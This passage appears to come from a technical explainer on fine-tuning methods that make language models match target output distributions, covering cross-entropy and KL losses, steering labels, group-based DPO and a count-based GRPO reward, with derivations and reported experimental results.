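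Gadhia and colleagues report no such check of the preference pairs, and a small imbalance in them would be hard to spot. By the formula for DPO's optimum, at a beta of 0.1 (OLMo 3's setting may differ), preferring stories about women in only 50.5% of comparisons with stories about men would multiply the odds of a story being about a woman rather than a man by 1.2.

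## Which training methods do match a target?

The training methods that get close to a target compare the model's output distribution with it during training. Supervised methods compare probabilities, while some newer reinforcement-learning methods count the answers in a batch of outputs and reward those that came up too rarely. DPO doesn't make this comparison, and its optimum depends on the reference model, on beta and on how often each answer is preferred in the training pairs.

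### Losses on probabilities

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning already aims at the right frequencies. Its loss, the cross-entropy, is the average of −ln(probability) over the example answers. Suppose that a share p of the examples say "woman" and the rest say "man", and that the model says "woman" with probability q. Then

L = −p·ln q − (1 − p)·ln(1 − q).

The slope with respect to q is (1 − p)/(1 − q) − p/q, which is zero only when q = p. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's frequencies equal those in the data, whatever the model's frequencies were before training. The loss rises steeply as a model collapses. With 60% women in the data, it goes from 0.67 at q = 0.6 to 1.85 at q = 0.99.

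The same holds for attributes with more values. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence of the model from the target plus a constant, so a KL loss on the same probabilities is lowest at the same distribution.

Developers can supply the target either by drawing example answers in the target proportions or by putting the full set of target probabilities into the loss for every example. A single example answer carries much less information than the full set of probabilities, since an answer of "woman" could come from a 60% target or a 99% one.

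Yiming Zhang and colleagues used the full-distribution approach in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024). They minimised the cross-entropy between the target and the model's distribution over valid outputs. Later researchers use their method as a baseline.

#### Gender and occupation in fixed sentences

Shrestha and Srinivasan applied a KL loss to the gender shares of 225 occupations. They trained on some occupations and sentence templates and tested on others. In three BERT-type models, which fill in missing words, training towards equal shares removed more than 99% of the KL divergence. Training towards American labour statistics removed only 60–67%, because a model can't match the real shares in a new occupation without some information about them.

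Their loss for real shares also adjusts the weights of male-dominated, female-dominated and balanced occupations during training. This adjustment made little difference overall, since a plain KL loss without it removed 61–65% of the divergence.

Training two Llama models towards real shares cut their average divergence from those shares by 54% and 57%. In the larger model, the divergence fell from 0.118 to 0.051. For an occupation that is 92% women, those values would correspond to a model that put the share of women at 62% before training and 74% after.

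These shares come from the model's loss on template sentences, not from sampled answers. Averaging that loss over tokens, as is usual, shrinks the measured differences, so the training could badly overshoot the target in real use. For an eight-token sentence, a measured split of 74/26 could mean true odds of about 4,000 to one, so a model that looked well matched could write about women almost every time.

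#### Random numbers as training data

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) did test sampled answers in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. They trained 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on requests for one random number from a named distribution. They used 24 families of distributions for training and kept another 12 for the test only, including coin flips and a choice among six outcomes with stated probabilities.

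They compared both ways of supplying the target. To put the full distribution into the loss, they had to convert the probabilities of complete numbers into probabilities for each next token. Suppose the target is 10 with probability 0.2, 12 with 0.3 and 25 with 0.5, and each digit is a token. The first digit should then be 1 or 2 with equal probability. After a 1, the next digit should be 0 with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6. The loss compares the model's probabilities with these at every step.

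The other version used sampled numbers as ordinary training examples. It took about ten times as many updates, but the results were similar. At an equal number of updates, the two versions were statistically indistinguishable.

Both versions typically reduced the error on new distributions by a factor of two to four. Baldelli and colleagues measured this error as the average distance between the sampled numbers and where a perfect sample would put them, relative to the width of the target. The reduction also held when they reworded the prompt. Asking the untrained models to write a random string first, as in Misaki and Akiba's method, helped some of them but worked less well than training.

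Baldelli and colleagues tested the 2024 method from Zhang and colleagues on four models, and it improved three of them. Its remaining error in next-token probabilities was 2.7 to 5.7 times as large as that of Baldelli and colleagues' newer method, despite seven times as many updates. That comparison favours the newer method because it used that method's own benchmark. On the older benchmark, with neither method trained on the task being tested, each did better on two of the four models.

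Training on numbers also changed answers to requests such as "name a random city". In Gemma-3-27B, the share of distinct answers among 100 answers rose from 6% to 40% with the full-distribution loss. The share rose significantly in eight of the 12 models, but it fell in both Llama models and in the smallest Qwen model. These requests state no target, so more distinct answers don't necessarily mean a better match to one.

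A better test is a task from Zhao and colleagues in which the model writes multiple-choice questions whose correct answers should be spread evenly across A, B, C and D. With the full-distribution loss, the total variation distance from equal shares fell from 0.28 to 0.18 in Qwen3-14B but rose from 0.07 to 0.19 in Llama-3.2-3B. It fell from 0.17 to 0.06 in GPT-OSS-20B, but far fewer of that model's outputs were still readable as multiple-choice questions.

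The trained models did substantially worse on school arithmetic problems, which was the clearest drawback of training. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on bare numbers teaches a model to answer briefly, which hurts tasks that need written reasoning. They also acknowledge that when the distribution is already written down, an ordinary random-number generator is exact and takes less computation. Training is more useful when the request only implies a distribution and nobody can easily list the valid answers.

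### A label before the answer

The method that Jiang and colleagues propose reduces the choice of attribute to a single token. It works as follows:

1. They assign a steering token to each value of the attribute, for example "0" for male and "1" for female, and put the matching token before every training answer.
2. A KL loss compares the model's probabilities for these tokens, directly after the prompt, with the target distribution.
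3. A second loss, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), trains on whole labelled answers. It is meant to make the text agree with its label.
4. When the model is in use, a program draws one steering token according to the model's probabilities for those tokens alone. The model then writes the answer that follows it.

Only the choice of label has to match the target distribution across samples. The rest of the text can be judged one answer at a time, because an answer that starts with the label for "female" only has to be about a woman. The wording of the labels hardly matters, since results were about the same with "man" and "woman" or "he" and "she" in place of the digits.

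Over the six data sets with short answers, the average MAE was 0.085 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.082 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.116 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.103 for Llama-3.2-1B. These errors were 11% to 37% lower than with plain supervised fine-tuning. Much of the improvement came from matching real US gender shares, where the average error over the four models fell from 0.20 to 0.11. Supervised fine-tuning was better in five of the 24 combinations of model and data set, four of which had equal gender shares as the target.

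The KL loss probably helps with real shares because every example includes the exact target for its occupation.

#### What each part contributes

Jiang and colleagues tested the two Qwen models with parts of the method removed or replaced. The table shows the MAE averaged over both models, with the UK and US combined for gender.

| Training | Gender, real shares | Gender, equal shares | Race | Sentiment |
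|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Without the KL loss on labels | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Without KTO | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| DPO in place of KTO | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The loss on the labels matters most. Without it, the method did worse than supervised fine-tuning on every attribute. With DPO in place of KTO, the method still worked fairly well on race and sentiment, though it collapsed on equal gender shares.

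A short calculation shows how little KTO contributes to an equal split. KTO uses the same log-ratio as DPO, R(y) = ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], and compares it with a reference point z, which reflects how far the whole model has moved. A preferred answer adds 1 − σ(β(R − z)) to the loss, and a rejected one adds 1 − σ(β(z − R)). Suppose that each gender has one standard answer, and write a and b for the values of σ(β(R − z)) for the answers with a woman and a man. A pair that the woman wins then has a loss of 1 − a + b, and a pair that the man wins has a loss of 1 + a − b. If women win a share p of the pairs, the average is

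L = 1 − (2p − 1)(a − b).

When p is 0.5, this is 1 for any a and b. KTO on balanced pairs therefore neither pulls the model towards an equal split nor pushes it away, so only the loss on the labels can move the model towards one. This may be why KTO alone gave such different results for the UK and the US, since nothing in its loss would correct a model that drifted. When the pairs are uneven, KTO alone favours the majority gender without limit, and the loss on the labels has to counteract this.

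It is less clear why removing KTO raises the error so much on real shares. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to losing the link between label and text. But then the error should also have risen for equal gender shares, and it barely changed. Their rejected answers also start with the label that fits them, so KTO never trains on a label paired with the wrong text. The link does seem to exist in the full method, where the share of answers that said "male" closely followed the probability of the male label across UK occupations. Supervised fine-tuning on labelled answers might be enough to produce it.

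#### New occupations

When Jiang and colleagues trained on the UK occupations and tested on the US ones, the method held up well.

| Model | Real shares, label method | Real shares, supervised | Equal shares, label method | Equal shares, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.078 | 0.158 | 0.050 | 0.189 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.095 | 0.187 | 0.061 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.101 |
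| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.088 | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.085 |

Plain supervised fine-tuning did better on equal shares in both Llama models, but the label method did better on real shares in all four models. In three of the four, the version trained on UK occupations matched the US shares better than the version trained on US occupations. The UK list is longer (25 occupations against 14), so variety in the training data may matter more than using data from the target country. The models must also be using what they learned earlier about who does which job, because the training data don't contain the shares for new occupations.

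This is the best argument for learning the label probabilities at all. If someone has already chosen a target for each occupation, a program can draw the label from that target with an ordinary random-number generator, without the KL loss. Jiang and colleagues don't compare their method with this simpler one.

The training seems to have preserved the models' general abilities, although one of the four tests, MMLU, is weak evidence of this. The models scored about 27% on this multiple-choice exam both before and after training. Guessing among its four options gives 25%, so their scores had little room to fall. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it barely changed the gender split in stories.

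### Preferences between groups of answers

A reader can tell from a group of ten stories, but not from one, that a model writes about women too often. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2025) therefore changes DPO to compare groups of outputs. For example, the winning group might be five pictures of software engineers of both genders, and the losing group five pictures of male engineers. Each group's score is the average of its members' DPO scores, and the loss is otherwise the same as in DPO. The paper adapts IPO in the same way.

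This lets the data express a preference for balance, but the loss still doesn't have its lowest point at balance. Let m be the difference between the DPO scores of an answer about a woman and one about a man. If women make up a share u of the winning group and v of the losing group, the difference between the group scores is (u − v)·m. Suppose the winning groups are half women and the losing groups 90% women. Then the loss for each pair is

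−ln σ(−0.4m),

which keeps falling as m becomes more negative. The model moves from too many women towards 50/50, and then past it towards all men, because the losing groups stay the same while the model changes. If the losing groups lean towards women and men equally often, the pushes cancel at m = 0, which leaves the reference model's split unchanged.

The experiments nevertheless produced more balanced outputs. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B to pick random whole numbers from a stated range, favouring groups of numbers spread evenly across the range over uneven groups. The group version of DPO gave more even probabilities than ordinary DPO on 80% of the test prompts, and the group version of IPO beat ordinary IPO on 95%. However, the researchers added a supervised loss on the winning answers to both group versions, because the models otherwise tended to give numbers outside the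 range. That loss is lowest when the distribution is even, so it probably helped make the outputs more balanced.

They also trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pictures of people in 40 occupations and tested it on ten others. They measured gender balance with the Simpson index, the chance that two randomly drawn pictures show different genders, which is at most 0.5 for two genders.

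| Training | Simpson index, gender | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.110 | 94/6 |
| Supervised | 0.318 | 80/20 |
| DPO | 0.283 | 83/17 |
| Group version of DPO | 0.353 | 77/23 |

All three kinds of training helped a lot, and comparing groups added a few percentage points. The DPO stages started from the supervised model. Compared with that model, ordinary DPO made the pictures slightly less balanced, and the group version made them slightly more balanced.

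For stories, the target was an even mix of genres such as horror, romance and science fiction. The KL divergence from that mix was 0.170 after DPO, 0.126 with groups of three and 0.142 with groups of five. The corresponding values for the IPO version were 0.125, 0.094 and 0.050. These are among the few results here for long texts. But the winning stories came from a newer model than the losing ones, and only the winning stories had prompts that named a genre, so the pairs differed in more than genre balance.

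### Rewards from counts

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of fixed losing groups because it trains on the model's current outputs. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a program samples a group of outputs for one prompt and gives each a reward. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward to get that output's advantage. Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

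Giving every output in a group the same reward for matching the target doesn't train the model, because each reward equals the group's average and every advantage is zero. If ten coin flips miss the target by a TV of 0.3, for example, each flip gets a reward of −0.3, the average is −0.3, and the model doesn't change. Arabi and colleagues confirmed this in a short trial run, where the updates were zero at every step.

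They also tried splitting 256 outputs into four subgroups and comparing the subgroups' scores. This produced a signal, but the median error on the main training targets was the same after training as before. The four subgroups come from the same model, so they differ mostly by chance. All the outputs in a subgroup also get equal credit. If one subgroup has 50 heads out of 64 and the others have 52, all 50 of its heads get a positive advantage even though the model already produces too many.

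#### Credit for each answer

The reward has to depend on both an output's answer and how often the rest of the group gave that answer. *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Anschel et al., 2025) uses such a reward. According to Arabi and colleagues, an output gets less reward the more often its answer appears in the group, relative to an equal share for every valid option. The method therefore works only for targets in which all valid options are equally likely.

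Arabi and colleagues extended the idea to any stated distribution over a finite set of answers. They call their reward the witness advantage:

A = 2(q − p).

Here q is the target probability of the output's answer, and p is the share of the other outputs in the group that give the same answer. The reward is positive if the answer is too rare and negative if it is too common.

Suppose a group of ten coin flips has eight heads and two tails, and the target is 50/50. For each head, seven of the other nine flips are heads, so p is 7/9 and the reward is 2(0.5 − 0.778) = −0.56. For each tail, one of the other nine is a tail, so p is 1/9 and the reward is 2(0.5 − 0.111) = +0.78. GRPO subtracts the group average of −0.29, which gives each head an advantage of −0.27 and each tail +1.07, so training makes tails more likely. With five heads and five tails, every flip gets the same reward of 0.11, so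 every advantage is zero and training changes nothing.

Unlike a fixed score, the reward for heads falls as heads become more common, so training can settle at a split such as 60/40. Before the subtraction, its expected value is twice the target probability minus the model's probability, which is zero exactly when the two agree. Arabi and colleagues prove that the average update then follows the steepest way down on

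Σ (model probability − target probability)²,

summed over all possible answers. Subtracting the group average adds a slight pull towards fewer answers. With groups of 64, this moves the ideal result by a TV of at most 0.016.

An output doesn't count itself in p, because doing so would roughly double that pull. The size of the reward matters too. Arabi and colleagues tested a version that recorded only whether an answer was too common or too rare. It worked about as well on most targets but failed on distributions with many rare outcomes, where the median TV was 0.60 instead of 0.10. With groups of 64, an answer with a target probability of 0.1% is absent from most groups, so each appearance looks too common or too rare regardless of the exact target. The simpler reward keeps raising such an answer's probability until it reaches about 1.1%.

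#### How far the training carries over

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 80 targets from five families of distributions. Training took about one hour on a single graphics processor. Excluding one family with many rare outcomes, the median excess TV on the training targets fell from 0.477 to 0.101. For the coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the model's probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is still eight times the target.

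They trained the same model on the same targets with cross-entropy, using Zhang and colleagues' 2024 method. The table compares the two methods on new parameters for familiar distributions, five new distribution families, and two tests of general ability. MMLU tests knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Excess TV, new parameters | Excess TV, new families | MMLU (%) | IFEval (%) |
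|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.483 | 0.589 | 58.4 | 51.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.094 | 0.406 | 48.2 | 28.1 |
| Witness advantage | 0.161 | 0.376 | 58.3 | 52.8 |

Cross-entropy was more accurate than the witness advantage on familiar distributions, but it lowered MMLU by 10 points and IFEval by 23. The witness advantage barely changed either score. On new families, the witness advantage removed only 36% of the error, slightly more than cross-entropy did, and its excess TV of 0.376 is still a poor match.

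The 36% reduction depends partly on the prompts. The test prompts for new families listed the valid outcomes, unlike the training prompts. When Arabi and colleagues trained on prompts that also listed them, the reduction was 24%, not much more than the 19% from choosing the best temperature for every target.

The large performance losses from cross-entropy training may be due to this training recipe. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning lowered IFEval scores by only one to four points. Baldelli and colleagues found losses in most small models, but several larger ones did slightly better on a set of general tests after training. Reinforcement learning may still reduce performance less, because it adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already gives, and this run also included a small KL penalty.

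The witness advantage did better on tasks with at most six possible answers. Arabi and colleagues trained the model to draw a ball from an urn with stated colour proportions, and to answer opinion questions as a person from a country whose answer shares were stated. On new prompts of both kinds, the excess TV fell by 80–92%. It fell by 61–72% on a task about different groups' book preferences, which the model had never trained on.

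They also removed the stated probabilities from the urn and opinion prompts, so the model had to infer them from the urn's contents or the country. The error still fell by 56–69%. This is closer to asking for real-world shares without stating them, a task that prompting handled badly. The training also lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points.

### Short answers and long texts

Apart from the genre experiment, the text results that favour these methods are mostly for short answers. Baldelli and colleagues trained on single numbers, and Arabi and colleagues limited training responses to 24 tokens. Sentiment is a partial exception, because Jiang and colleagues' label method reduced the error in sentiment for stories.

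In principle, the witness advantage could work on stories about nurses. The proof only requires a parser that assigns every output to one of a fixed set of values, and a classifier could do this for the main character's gender. Training would then match the frequencies of the classifier's labels. If it mislabelled 5% of women and 5% of men, a labelled share of 10% women would mean a true share of about 5.6%. Each update would also need dozens of complete stories instead of one-word answers. Arabi and colleagues leave free-form text to future work.
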